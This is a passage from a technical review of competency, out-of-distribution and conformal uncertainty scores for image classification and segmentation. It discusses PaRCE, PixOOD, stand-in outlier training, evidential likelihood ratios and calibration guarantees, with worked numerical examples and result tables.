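To calibrate the score, Pohland and Tomlin choose z so that the average score on held-out familiar images is as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on them. This sets one average and leaves the individual levels free. Suppose half the images score 0.99 and half score 0.81:

| Accuracy at 0.99 | Accuracy at 0.81 | Mean score | Overall accuracy | ECE |
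|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

All three cases pass the test exactly. In the last one, the images with the higher score are the less reliable ones.

The paper's "calibration curves" cannot distinguish these cases because they plot the mean score and the overall accuracy against z, and the best z is where the two lines are closest. Testing calibration at each score level would require plotting accuracy against the score itself.

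The procedure can also distort the familiarity factor, which never exceeds 1 and so can only lower the softmax confidence. If the mean confidence is 0.98 and the accuracy is 0.90, matching the means requires an average familiarity of about 0.92, even when all the images are familiar. The constant then corrects for overconfident labels by lowering the familiarity scores of ordinary images. If the classifier is underconfident, no value of z can make the means equal.

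A second experiment gives some indirect evidence about the score's levels. Pohland and Tomlin altered the brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation of familiar images, and grouped the alterations by how accurate the classifier remained. The score tended to be near 1 where accuracy was above 90%, near 0 where it was below 50%, and in between otherwise. Its AUROC for separating the above-90% group from the below-50% group was 0.83 to 0.87, higher than that of any of the eleven other scores. The score therefore follows large changes in accuracy, though nobody measured how closely its values match accuracy.

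### Scores for regions

The regional version of PaRCE applies the same formula to segments. Each segment's average reconstruction loss comes from a network trained to fill in missing segments. The means and standard deviations come from held-out segments, and a new constant z again matches the mean score to accuracy. The classifier still labels whole images, so the regional score is closer to a familiarity score. Even if perfectly calibrated, it would not be the probability that a pixel's own label is right.

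Pohland and Tomlin compared it with seven methods for locating anomalies. Two of them are PaDiM, which fits Gaussians to the features of image patches, and a student–teacher method, which trains one network to imitate another on familiar images and looks for places where they disagree. These results are for familiar and unfamiliar pixels within the same images:

| Test | PaRCE, AUROC | PaRCE, FPR95 | PaDiM, AUROC | PaDiM, FPR95 | Student–teacher, AUROC | Student–teacher, FPR95 |
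|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.98 | 7% | 0.98 | 9% | 0.95 | 32% |
| Signs | 0.89 | 54% | 0.86 | 44% | 0.69 | 72% |
| Park | 0.74 | 94% | 0.84 | 73% | 0.92 | 39% |

On the park photographs, PaRCE's regional score has an FPR95 of 94%, which makes it useless at that threshold. Pohland and Tomlin attribute this to the segmentation algorithm. The student–teacher method did far better on the same photographs, so the scenes are not impossibly hard.

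Reconstruction may also have a more basic weakness. *InFeR* (2025), a study of camera-based robot navigation, reports that reconstruction-based methods struggle to detect blocked paths when there are few visual features. A plain wall across a corridor is easy to reconstruct, even if the robot has never seen one there.

### Driving around unfamiliar obstacles

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) used both kinds of score to steer a simulated lunar vehicle. The vehicle's classifier had been trained on types of terrain, such as smooth ground and crater edges, but not on the astronauts, ladders and living quarters in the vehicle's path.

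The most elaborate controller samples 128 possible paths. If the score for the whole image is at least 0.8, the controller picks the path that makes the best progress towards the goal. Otherwise it first discards every path that crosses a region scoring below 0.8 on the regional map. If no path remains, the vehicle backs up and turns. Simpler controllers use only one kind of score, or always back up and turn when a score is low.

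Each controller made ten attempts at each of five routes:

| Scores used | Response to a low score | Reached the goal in time | Collided at least once | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 70% | 69.6 |
| Whole image | Turn | 10% | 4% | 82.9 |
| Regional | Turn | 90% | 10% | 66.3 |
| Regional | Choose another path | 88% | 8% | 66.6 |
| Both | Turn | 88% | 2% | 66.4 |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 4% | 64.1 |

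A vehicle could collide and still reach its goal, so the percentages in a row can add up to more than 100. The whole-image score prevented most collisions, but the vehicle rarely reached its goal because it turned away whenever something unfamiliar was in view. Regional scores let it go around the object, which raised the number of successful runs from 5 to at least 44 out of 50, but they did not make it safer than the whole-image score. Collision rates differed little among the five competency-aware controllers, since 2% is one run and 10% is five.

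The experiment is good evidence that regional scores help a vehicle get past unfamiliar obstacles, but it does not establish the probabilistic safety in the paper's title. A threshold of 0.8 limits the chance of error to 20% only if the scores are calibrated. Even then, the lowest score along a path can overstate the probability that the whole path is safe. If a path crossed ten regions, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being safe, the chance that all ten were safe would be 0.11. The experiment was also run on the simulated moon, where the regional scores work best.

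Some collisions happened because the camera had a narrow field of view and the vehicle kept no record of obstacles once they were out of view. Others came from errors in the scores. Pohland and Tomlin suggest adding a memory of recent scores and using better segmentation. They leave tasks other than classification to future work.

### Low scores without a region to blame

A regional map cannot explain a low score caused by the whole image being too bright or noisy. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) addresses such cases by generating a similar image with a high PaRCE score, so that comparing the two images shows what was wrong. An autoencoder's reconstruction often works as this second image, because it tends to remove noise, correct the brightness or replace a strange object with ordinary ground.

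They then asked Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to name the cause of each low score. They used 600 low-scoring images from each of the lunar and sign datasets, with six known causes. Adding the generated image raised the share of correct explanations from 19% to as much as 37% for the lunar images and 31% for the signs. Most of the gain came from images where noise was the cause. The model almost never detected the unfamiliar digit 2, with or without the generated image. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, it was nearly always right even without the generated images.

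One of the less successful ways of generating images adjusted the pixels directly to raise the competency score while keeping the image visually similar. This pushed the score above the threshold for 98% of the low-scoring sign images and 80% of the lunar ones, generally without correcting what was wrong with them. Some of the changes were hard to see. A high competency score can therefore be misleading if someone has tampered with the image, as Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues found for the largest logit.

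## Training prototypes and scores read as error rates, from 2024

PaRCE's familiarity factor lies between 0 and 1, but its value depends on a constant chosen to match the classifier's accuracy. A familiarity score can have a more definite meaning if it is an error rate, the share of familiar pixels that look at least as odd as the new one. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2024) proposed such a score for individual pixels, and a journal version with the same title (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025, published in 2026) extended it. Both build on a whole-image detector from *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023).

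### From patches to prototypes

PixOOD takes its feature vectors from DINOv2 without changing that network. DINOv2 divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and computes 1,024 features for each. PixOOD avoids searching millions of training patches by storing prototypes, points that each represent many patches.

The 2023 detector stored one average feature vector per class. That is too crude for patches, because a wheel and a windscreen both belong to "car" but have very different features. PixOOD stores up to 1,000 prototypes per class, or at most 19,000 vectors for 19 classes, compared with the 100,000 that Galesso and colleagues kept for their nearest-neighbour search.

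The usual way to find prototypes is k-means, which assigns each training point to its closest prototype and minimises the squared distances. Squaring gives stray points a lot of influence, since one point 10 units away counts as much as 100 points 1 unit away. PixOOD uses plain distances and starts by sharing each point among several prototypes. If d(x_i, c_k) is the distance from training patch x_i to prototype c_k, the prototype's share of the patch is

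w_ik = exp(−d(x_i, c_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(−d(x_i, c_j)/τ)

The constant τ falls from 2.0 to 0.5 during training. For a patch at distances 1 and 2 from two prototypes, the closer one's share rises from 62% to 88%. Soft assignment early in training makes the prototypes less likely to settle into a poor arrangement.

The training loss for a class with N patches is

L = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k w_ik × (d(x_i, c_k)/β_k + log β_k)

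Each prototype has its own scale β_k, which training adjusts along with its position. The log term stops training from reducing the loss to almost zero by making every scale very large, and it makes the best scale equal to the average distance to the patches that the prototype represents. Moving a prototype 0.1 units closer to its patches lowers their loss by 0.2 if the scale is 0.5, but by only 0.02 if the scale is 5. Prototypes in crowded parts of feature space therefore fit their patches more closely. The aim is for each prototype to represent a similar number of patches, so that the distance to the nearest prototype is small where training patches are common.

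Some prototypes still end up representing almost nothing. PixOOD keeps a running total of each prototype's shares and moves the prototype to a randomly chosen training patch if the total falls below half of an equal share. Of the 50 prototypes in a small artificial example, 9 were useful with soft k-means, 15 with plain distances and the scale term, and 32 once these resets were added.

Vojíř and colleagues also derive the loss as a bound on the likelihood of a mixture of Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and longer tails than Gaussians. The loss matches this likelihood only loosely for 1,024 features, because the likelihood then contains a much larger multiple of log β_k than the loss does.

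### Two numbers for each patch

Alongside the prototypes, PixOOD trains a small two-layer classifier on the DINOv2 features. For a given class, each patch is then a point in a plane whose coordinates are the classifier's logit for that class and the distance to the nearest prototype of that class. The deer may have the same person logit as an ordinary person and still lie far from every person prototype.

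Estimating densities is hard with 1,024 features but practical in a plane. PixOOD fits a Gaussian, p(z|familiar), to the training patches of the class, where z is the pair of numbers. It has no examples of unfamiliar patches, so it assumes they follow a very broad Gaussian centred on zero. The reasoning for centring on zero comes from the 2023 detector. In a space with many dimensions, a random feature vector is nearly at right angles to the direction that signals any given class, so its logit should be near zero. That detector also converted the distance d to a similarity, 1/(1 + d), which is zero for an infinitely distant image. Vojíř and colleagues set the width of the broad Gaussian by trial.

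The two densities give a likelihood ratio:

r(z) = p(z|familiar) / p(z|unfamiliar)

Suppose a rule may reject at most 5% of familiar patches. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the rule that accepts the fewest unfamiliar patches rejects every patch whose ratio of familiar to unfamiliar density is below some threshold. This holds only if both densities are right.

A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, as it does in DBCal's. The ratio still depends on an arbitrary choice of outlier distribution. If that distribution is very broad, its density hardly varies among familiar patches, so the ratio ranks them almost as the familiar density alone would.

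### From a ratio to an error rate

In the last step, PixOOD replaces the ratio with a frequency. For each of 4 million grid points on the plane, it calculates the share of familiar patches that a threshold at that point's ratio would reject. The score is 1 minus that share.

Suppose the logit and the distance vary independently in the "person" class and the outlier density is nearly constant. A patch *a* standard deviations from the average logit and *b* standard deviations from the average distance is then at least as typical as a fraction exp(−(*a*² + *b*²)/2) of familiar patches.

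| Patch | Logit | Distance | Familiar patches at least as odd | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 0.5 below average | 0.5 above average | 78% | 0.22 |
| Half-hidden person | 2 below | 1 above | 8% | 0.92 |
| Deer | average | 3.5 above | 0.2% | 0.998 |
| Unusually clear person | 3 above | average | 1% | 0.989 |

The deer gets the highest score even though its logit is ordinary. As a side effect, a patch can look odd because the classifier is more certain than usual, as the last row shows. Centring the outlier distribution on zero counteracts this, but only slightly if the distribution is very broad.

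### What a score of 0.95 means

A score of 0.95 means that a threshold set at 0.95 would reject 5% of familiar pixels, not that the pixel has a 95% chance of being unfamiliar. That chance also depends on how common unfamiliar pixels are and what share of them the threshold rejects.

Take 100,000 pixels, of which 1% are unfamiliar, and suppose that a threshold of 0.95 catches 80% of those. It flags 800 unfamiliar pixels and 5% of the 99,000 familiar ones, which is 4,950. Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged pixels, about 14%, are unfamiliar. In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar pixels, c the share of them caught and ε the share of familiar pixels rejected, then

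share of flagged pixels that are unfamiliar = πc / (πc + (1 − π)ε)

With c = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the result varies enormously:

| Unfamiliar pixels in the images | Flagged pixels that are unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

Reading 0.95 as a 95% chance is therefore roughly right only when about half of all pixels are unfamiliar. A pixel that only just reaches 0.95 is usually less likely to be unfamiliar than these figures suggest, because they include pixels with much higher scores. For half of the flagged pixels to be unfamiliar when π is 1%, the threshold would have to flag only 0.8% of familiar pixels while still flagging 80% of unfamiliar ones. Vojíř and colleagues say the useful scores are those in the tail, such as 0.95 and above.

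### Whether the promised rate holds

Vojíř and colleagues call the score calibrated, which in the 2023 paper meant that one threshold rejects the same share of every class. Ordinary logits don't have that property. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a logit threshold of 10 rejected clearly different shares of the ten classes. Fitting a separate Gaussian and threshold for each class equalises the shares if the Gaussians are accurate.

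A 5% error rate may not hold on new photographs, because PixOOD fits the rates on the same training images as the classifier and the prototypes. New patches will probably lie somewhat further from the prototypes, so more than 5% of them may exceed the threshold. The frozen DINOv2 features should limit this effect, since they were not fitted to those images' labels.

The rates also depend on the assumption that the distances follow a Gaussian distribution. Vojíř and colleagues found this a reasonable approximation for whole images but warned that it could fail for a class made up of several clusters. Errors in the assumed shape matter most in the tail, where the score is most useful. Suppose the distances followed an exponential distribution, which has a much longer tail than a Gaussian with the same mean and spread. A threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar patches on distance alone would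 reject 7%, and one meant to reject 0.1% would reject 1.7%.

A third problem is that the calibration leaves out difficult patches. PixOOD keeps a training patch only if more than 90% of its labels belong to one class, but it scores every patch in a new image. The promised 5% therefore doesn't cover patches that straddle the edge between road and pavement. In the examples shown in the journal version, the per-class scores consistently raised false alarms at such edges.

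The threshold also has a different meaning in each version of the method. The original version has a separate plane for each class, so a threshold of 0.95 should reject 5% of road pixels and 5% of person pixels. The journal paper adds a unified version with a single plane, whose coordinates are the largest logit and the distance to the nearest prototype of any class. At the same threshold, this version should reject 5% of all familiar pixels combined, but the rate can differ widely between classes. For example, if road made up 90% of the familiar pixels and people 10%, rejecting 2% of the road pixels and 32% of the person pixels would give exactly 5% overall.

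Combining the per-class scores into one weakens even the per-class guarantee. If the score for the most likely class is used, a familiar pixel that the model mislabels may look unusual for that class. With the lowest score over all classes, a threshold of 0.95 should reject at most 5% of familiar pixels, and possibly far fewer.

Vojíř and colleagues clearly define the score as an error rate, but they do not report measuring that rate on held-out images. They report AP, FPR95 and similar measures, which do not show whether a threshold of 0.95 rejects 5% of familiar pixels or 15%. The score's accuracy as an error rate is therefore undemonstrated, though testing it would be easy and would require only ordinary labelled photographs not used in training.

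### What each part contributes

The evidence that PixOOD ranks pixels well is much stronger. Vojíř and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and averaged the results over three sets of road images, counting only pixels in the road area:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 73.93 | 6.93 |
| Distance to the nearest of 1,000 prototypes alone | 81.10 | 5.65 |
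| Both numbers, one mean per class | 88.14 | 3.49 |
| Both, 200 prototypes from soft k-means | 93.01 | 2.26 |
| Both, 200 prototypes from the full clustering method | 94.11 | 1.82 |
| Both, 1,000 prototypes from the full clustering method | 94.80 | 1.64 |

Combining the two numbers appears to matter most. Even with a single mean per class, the combination beat distance to 1,000 prototypes by 7 points. Using 200 prototypes added about 5 more points, but the new clustering loss and resets added only 1.1 over soft k-means. Going from 200 to 1,000 prototypes added 0.7 points and lengthened clustering from 5 hours to 17.

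Part of the gain comes from the full version scoring each pixel only against "road" and "pavement", which should make anything else within the road area stand out. Softmax confidence and the unified version don't use this prior knowledge. The unified version's AP on the same images was 87.08, which is 13 points above softmax confidence but well below the full version's 94.80.

PixOOD also enlarges the feature map sevenfold before scoring, which helps with objects smaller than a patch. Without this step, the AP was 92.14. The enlargement raises the time to process an image of about 2,000 × 1,000 pixels from 1.2 to 4.7 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, which is too slow for a moving car.

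### The road and the whole image

The results fall sharply when the evaluation covers the whole image instead of only the road. This table compares ways of choosing the final score. The road figures are averages over the same three datasets, and the whole-image figures are averages over RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

| Score | Road, AP | Road, FPR95 | Whole image, AP | Whole image, FPR95 |
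|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of road and pavement | 94.80 | 1.64 | 25.82 | 57.64 |
| Lowest over all classes | 72.85 | 13.78 | 51.61 | 17.59 |
| Most likely class | 78.69 | 12.46 | 55.21 | 18.33 |
| Unified | 87.08 | 3.56 | 76.75 | 7.88 |

The sharp drop in the first row is expected, because a score that covers only road and pavement also flags cars and sky. The unified version did best on whole images, about 22 points above the best per-class alternative. Equalizing rejection rates across classes therefore made the ranking considerably worse.

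The difference between road and whole-image scoring also explains why PixOOD's AP is 96.39 on RoadAnomaly, where only the road area is scored, but 68.88 on RoadAnomaly21, where the whole image is scored. The unified version raised the whole-image figure to 86.00. PixOOD's large lead on Lost & Found in the comparison by Mu and colleagues probably has much the same cause. Its 93.55 is for the road alone, whereas the 74.80 listed for UNO nearly matches the whole-image result of 74.75 for the version of UNO trained without real stand-in outliers. On the road alone, that version reaches 89.38, and the version trained with such outliers reaches 93.56.

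Many of PixOOD's false alarms are on mountains, forests and known objects that look unusual, such as a convertible with a see-through roof. Vojíř and colleagues argue that the method is meant to detect anything unlike the training images, which is useful in many applications. That is a fair defence of PixOOD as a familiarity score, but a warning about a strange-looking car that the model labels correctly is of little use to a driver.

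The method also misses objects whose parts all look normal. In photographs of factory products, it didn't detect two switched cables, because each cable looked right on its own.

### The dispute over stand-in outliers

PixOOD trains without stand-in outliers, such as objects pasted in from COCO. Vojíř and colleagues object to these on principle because using them means assuming something about what anomalies look like, and anomalies are by definition unanticipated. PixOOD's broad Gaussian centred on zero is also an assumption, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of object.

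*Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2024) introduces UNO, which adds an outlier class to the network's K known classes. Its score combines the uncertainty about the known classes with the probability of the outlier class. A blurred road edge should raise only the uncertainty, while an object resembling the stand-in outliers used in training should raise the outlier probability. Many earlier methods instead trained the network to be uncertain about stand-in outliers, so they could not tell an outlier from a merely ambiguous pixel.

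Vojíř and colleagues compared PixOOD with UNO and two other methods. RbA flags regions that every known class rejects, and EAM classifies whole regions instead of single pixels. These are the average APs on RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes Lost & Found, counting whole images:

| Method | With stand-in outliers | Without |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 85.22 | 78.59 |
| EAM | 76.11 | 61.48 |
| RbA | 75.78 | 70.24 |
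| PixOOD, unified | – | 76.75 |

All three methods that could use stand-ins improved by 6 to 15 points with them. UNO was also ahead of PixOOD without stand-ins, but Vojíř and colleagues point out that this version of UNO still trains on artificially generated anomalies. PixOOD had the best average in their comparison among methods that used no outliers of any kind.

Real stand-ins helped UNO more on RoadObstacle21 than on RoadAnomaly21. On the hidden labels of RoadAnomaly21, UNO scored 96.33 with real stand-ins and 96.10 with only artificial ones. On RoadObstacle21, it scored 93.19 and 88.97, respectively.

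None of this shows how the methods cope with truly unexpected objects, since the stand-ins may include the same kinds of object as the test images. A test on Indian streets offers some evidence about new surroundings. The ISSU benchmark compares methods trained on Indian scenes with methods trained on Cityscapes, using the same Indian test images. The table shows AP on its still images:

| Method | Road, trained in India | Road, trained on Cityscapes | Whole image, trained in India | Whole image, trained on Cityscapes |
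|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO, with stand-ins | 94.0 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 55.5 |
| RbA, with stand-ins | 95.8 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 56.4 |
| RbA, without | 92.7 | 62.4 | 75.7 | 43.3 |
| PixOOD, road and pavement | 93.1 | 92.3 | – | – |
| PixOOD, unified | 79.7 | 74.2 | 50.5 | 26.6 |

Within the road area, PixOOD's score barely fell with the change of country, while UNO's fell 28 points. This isn't clear evidence against stand-ins, because RbA did better with them than without in both settings, and PixOOD's advantage may come from its DINOv2 features. Over the whole image, PixOOD had the lowest AP even when trained on Indian images, and training on Cityscapes instead cut that AP almost in half.

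### A likelihood ratio learned from stand-ins

In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) defend stand-ins but accept that they are imperfect. They argue that the density of familiar features alone is unreliable when unfamiliar objects have similar features, and that learning the difference between two groups is easier than modelling each one. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024) had already used a likelihood ratio with DINOv2 features in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*. Hölle and colleagues add a way to handle uncertainty about the ratio.

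They paste COCO objects into Cityscapes photographs and train a small classifier to separate the pasted patches from the rest. If the classifier gives a patch the probability q of being pasted, and a share π of the training patches are pasted, then

p(x|pasted) / p(x|familiar) = q/(1 − q) × (1 − π)/π

This ratio is inverted relative to PixOOD's, so a high value marks an unfamiliar patch. With q = 0.8, the ratio is 4 when half of the patches are pasted and 396 when only 1% are. The last factor is the same for every patch, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and Hölle and colleagues leave it out.

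An ordinary classifier can give extreme values of q for patches unlike anything in training. Hölle and colleagues therefore use an evidential output, like that of Brosch and colleagues but with only two classes. The network outputs evidence that the patch is familiar, e₀, and evidence that it is an outlier, e₁. The score is

(e₁ + 1) / (e₀ + 1)

The training loss rewards evidence for the right answer and penalises evidence for the wrong one. Four simple cases show the effect:

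| Patch resembles | e₀ | e₁ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patches | 99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Pasted objects | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Both | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An object unlike anything in training gets a score near 1, well above the score of an ordinary road patch but below that of anything resembling a pasted object. The network's outputs distinguish the last two cases, but the score does not. The deer should be easy to detect because COCO contains cows and horses. Detecting a stranger object would depend on the network assigning it little evidence of familiarity.

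Hölle and colleagues illustrate the idea with two overlapping Gaussians, centred at −0.4 and 0.4. Far from the data, the ordinary classifier became very confident, while the evidential one produced little evidence. The high confidence was correct in this example, because at x = 6 the second Gaussian is about 120 times as dense as the first, so the true probability of the second class is 0.99. Caution makes sense only if real outliers may differ from those used in training, as they may on the road.

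The results on road images are more persuasive, because the two classifiers had the same features and layers and differed only in their output and loss:

| Test set | Ordinary, AP | Evidential, AP | Ordinary, FPR95 | Evidential, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 92.64 | 94.19 | 7.74 | 5.82 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 86.58 | 91.07 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| LostAndFound | 73.67 | 80.90 | 6.63 | 1.20 |
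| RoadAnomaly | 91.26 | 92.95 | 5.90 | 4.81 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.92 | 95.44 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Average | 87.41 | 90.91 | 4.41 | 2.50 |

The evidential version was better on all five datasets. The largest gain was on LostAndFound, whose boxes and pallets look least like the pasted objects, as expected if the method makes the network depend less on those objects.

Hölle and colleagues also claim that their evidential method has the lowest average FPR95 of any method, but on the four sets where they give results for UNO, UNO averages 2.40 and the evidential method 2.83. They list UNO's average as 3.52, which doesn't match those four results. The two methods' APs on these sets are almost equal, at 93.3 for UNO and 93.4 for the evidential method. UNO had the advantage of training on more street scenes and a more varied collection of outliers.

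Because PixOOD uses the same size of DINOv2 network, also without changing it, the two methods offer a closer comparison of training with and without stand-ins. These are APs from the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark:

| Test set | PixOOD, unified | PixOOD, road and pavement | Ordinary classifier with stand-ins | Evidential classifier with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 86.00 | – | 92.64 | 94.19 |
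| RoadObstacle21 | 82.61 | 88.90 | 86.58 | 91.07 |
| LostAndFound | 64.16 | 85.07 | 73.67 | 80.90 |

Stand-ins give better results on all three sets when neither method is given advance information about which part of the scene matters. When the task is only to detect what lies on the road, PixOOD can use that information, and it beats both classifiers on LostAndFound. Stand-ins therefore seem worth using for whole scenes, at least when the unknown objects are of the kinds found in current benchmarks, but the case for them is much weaker when the task already defines what is normal.

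Like PixOOD's score, Hölle and colleagues' score is not the probability that a pixel is unfamiliar. Even if a ratio of 100 were exact, it would mean only about a 50% chance when 1% of pixels are unfamiliar. The ratio also describes pasted COCO objects rather than the objects a car will meet, and nobody has measured its calibration. Unlike PixOOD's score, it doesn't indicate how many familiar pixels a given threshold would reject. In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2025) say that choosing a threshold for pixel scores is difficult and that the resulting detections are often fragmented and full of false alarms. They apply likelihood ratios to whole segments of the image instead.

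## Guarantees from a limited set of labelled images, from 2024

Anyone who uses labelled photographs to set a threshold or correct a confidence needs to know how far off the result could be on new ones. Standard bounds on this error depend on the number of independent observations, which in segmentation is far smaller than the number of pixels.

### How much a million pixels are worth

Suppose that a network gives 1,000,000 calibration pixels about the same confidence and labels 70% of them correctly. If the pixels were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the gap between the observed frequency p̂ and the true frequency p:

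P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of pixels and ε is the margin of error. With n = 1,000,000, the right-hand side equals 5% when ε is 0.0014, so the margin at 95% confidence is only 0.14 percentage points.

Neighbouring pixels are not independent, since a network that mislabels one pixel of a bus usually mislabels the next one too. As an extreme case, suppose the labels in each 30 × 30 patch of pixels are either all right or all wrong. The calibration set then contains only about 1,111 independent observations, and the margin becomes thirty times as wide, at 4.1 percentage points.

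Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, proved a general version of this result. If correlation extends over about r pixels, an n × n image is equivalent to about n²/r² independent samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. An image of 10,000 × 10,000 pixels with r = 30 would be equivalent to roughly 110,000 samples, not 100 million. The proof shows that an algorithm can reach this rate using only pixels far enough apart to be nearly independent. It also constructs an image of uniform r × r squares, from which no algorithm can learn more than it could from one pixel per square. Real images may be more informative than this worst case. Young also shows that testing on randomly chosen pixels can make confidence intervals too narrow by a factor proportional to r, which supports testing on separate blocks with gaps between them.

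The proof assumes that dependence fades with distance. In photographs some of it doesn't, because all the pixels share the same weather, lighting and camera. Suppose that any two pixels in a photograph have a correlation of ρ in whether their labels are right. For estimating an overall accuracy, N photographs of m pixels each are then worth

Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pixels. With 50 photographs of a million pixels and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 5,000 instead of 50 million. A sharper camera would hardly help, because the number can never exceed N/ρ, but more photographs would.

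### A set of labels for each pixel

Conformal prediction gives each pixel a set of possible labels and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. Brunekreef, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, apply it to segmentation as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
2. For each of n calibration pixels, compute a nonconformity score, 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
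3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Give a new pixel every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration pixels and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.60, each new pixel gets every label whose probability is at least 0.40. The road edge, with probabilities of 0.55 for road and 0.45 for pavement, gets both labels, while a clear patch of road gets only one.

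The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration pixels and the new pixel were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new pixel's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the network is badly calibrated, but a poor network will produce larger sets.

### Coverage on average and at each position

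Coverage is the share of pixels whose set contains the right label. An average coverage of 90% can hide large differences, such as 99% in the centre of the image and 81% near the edges. Brunekreef and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of calibrating. Imagewise calibration pools the scores of all pixels and uses one q everywhere, so it targets only average coverage. Pixelwise calibration computes a separate q for each position from the scores at that position, so 100 calibration images provide only 100 scores for each q.

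The paper's own method is a compromise that pools scores from similar positions. It first computes a "non-conformity curve" at each position, which gives the score at every quantile. It then groups positions with similar curves and computes one new curve from each group's pooled scores. For the "person" class, using 20,000 COCO images, the groups formed concentric rings like those in Kandinsky's paintings. People were most common near the centre, and those near the border were probably harder to recognise.

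With only 100 images, the individual curves were too noisy for k-means clustering to find the rings. Two other versions therefore assume rings and fit only their shape, one with a genetic algorithm and the other with smooth curves built from Fourier series. The table gives the mean coverage error, which summarises the gap between target and observed coverage at 20 levels. The medical images are CT scans of the pancreas.

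| Calibration | COCO, 20,000 images | COCO, 100 images | CT, 77 patients | CT, 27 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.217 | 0.249 |
| Imagewise | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.177 | 0.175 |
| k-means groups | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.145 | 0.168 |
| Rings, genetic algorithm | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| Rings, Fourier curves | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.152 | 0.165 |

Imagewise calibration was no better with 20,000 images than with 100, so its error came from treating different positions the same way, not from too little data. The error of pixelwise calibration, by contrast, more than doubled when there were few images. With 100 images, pooling by rings cut the pixelwise error roughly in half.

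These improvements were measured, but they are not guaranteed for each position, because the positions in a group still differ somewhat and Brunekreef and colleagues form the groups from the same images they use to compute q. The groups also depend on the task. Concentric rings suit photographs with a centred subject, but images from a car's camera, with road below and sky above, would probably need horizontal bands.

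### Why the number of images still matters

Even the average guarantee needs care when the scores come from a limited number of photographs. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) studies data that come in groups, such as pupils in classrooms. Pupils in the same classroom resemble each other, so pooling pupils from different classrooms and applying the usual formula is not valid in general. Pixels are grouped in photographs in the same way.

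Their correction gives each of K calibration groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its members, and puts the remaining 1/(K + 1) on an infinitely high score. The threshold q is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. For photographs with equal numbers of pixels, this amounts to taking a slightly higher percentile of the pooled scores:

(1 − α)(K + 1)/K

With α = 10% and 50 photographs, q is the 91.8th percentile instead of the 90th. With fewer than nine photographs, q is infinite and every pixel gets every label, however many pixels they contain. The guarantee covers a pixel chosen at random from a new photograph. If no two photographs share a score, the coverage is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). For 50 photographs, that is between 90% and 93.9%.

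A guarantee for every individual input would be much more useful, but Lee and colleagues cite proofs that it is impossible without further assumptions. For a numerical prediction from continuous inputs, the intervals would have to be infinitely wide.

Other methods guarantee something about a whole image, but nothing about any one pixel. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024) limits the average value of a chosen loss for masks with several labels per pixel. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shrinks a predicted region until, with a chosen probability, the remaining false positives make up no more than a set share, such as 5%, of the original prediction. *CONSIGN* (2025) argues that ignoring the dependence between pixels makes label sets larger than necessary, even when coverage holds.

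### Rejecting pixels class by class

A robot may have little use for a set such as "road or pavement" and may prefer either one label or none. Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, built a pipeline that rejects uncertain pixels. They fine-tune a network to produce evidential outputs and compute an aleatoric and an epistemic score from them. For each predicted class c, they then choose the highest threshold τ at which the error rate among accepted calibration pixels stays within a target α:

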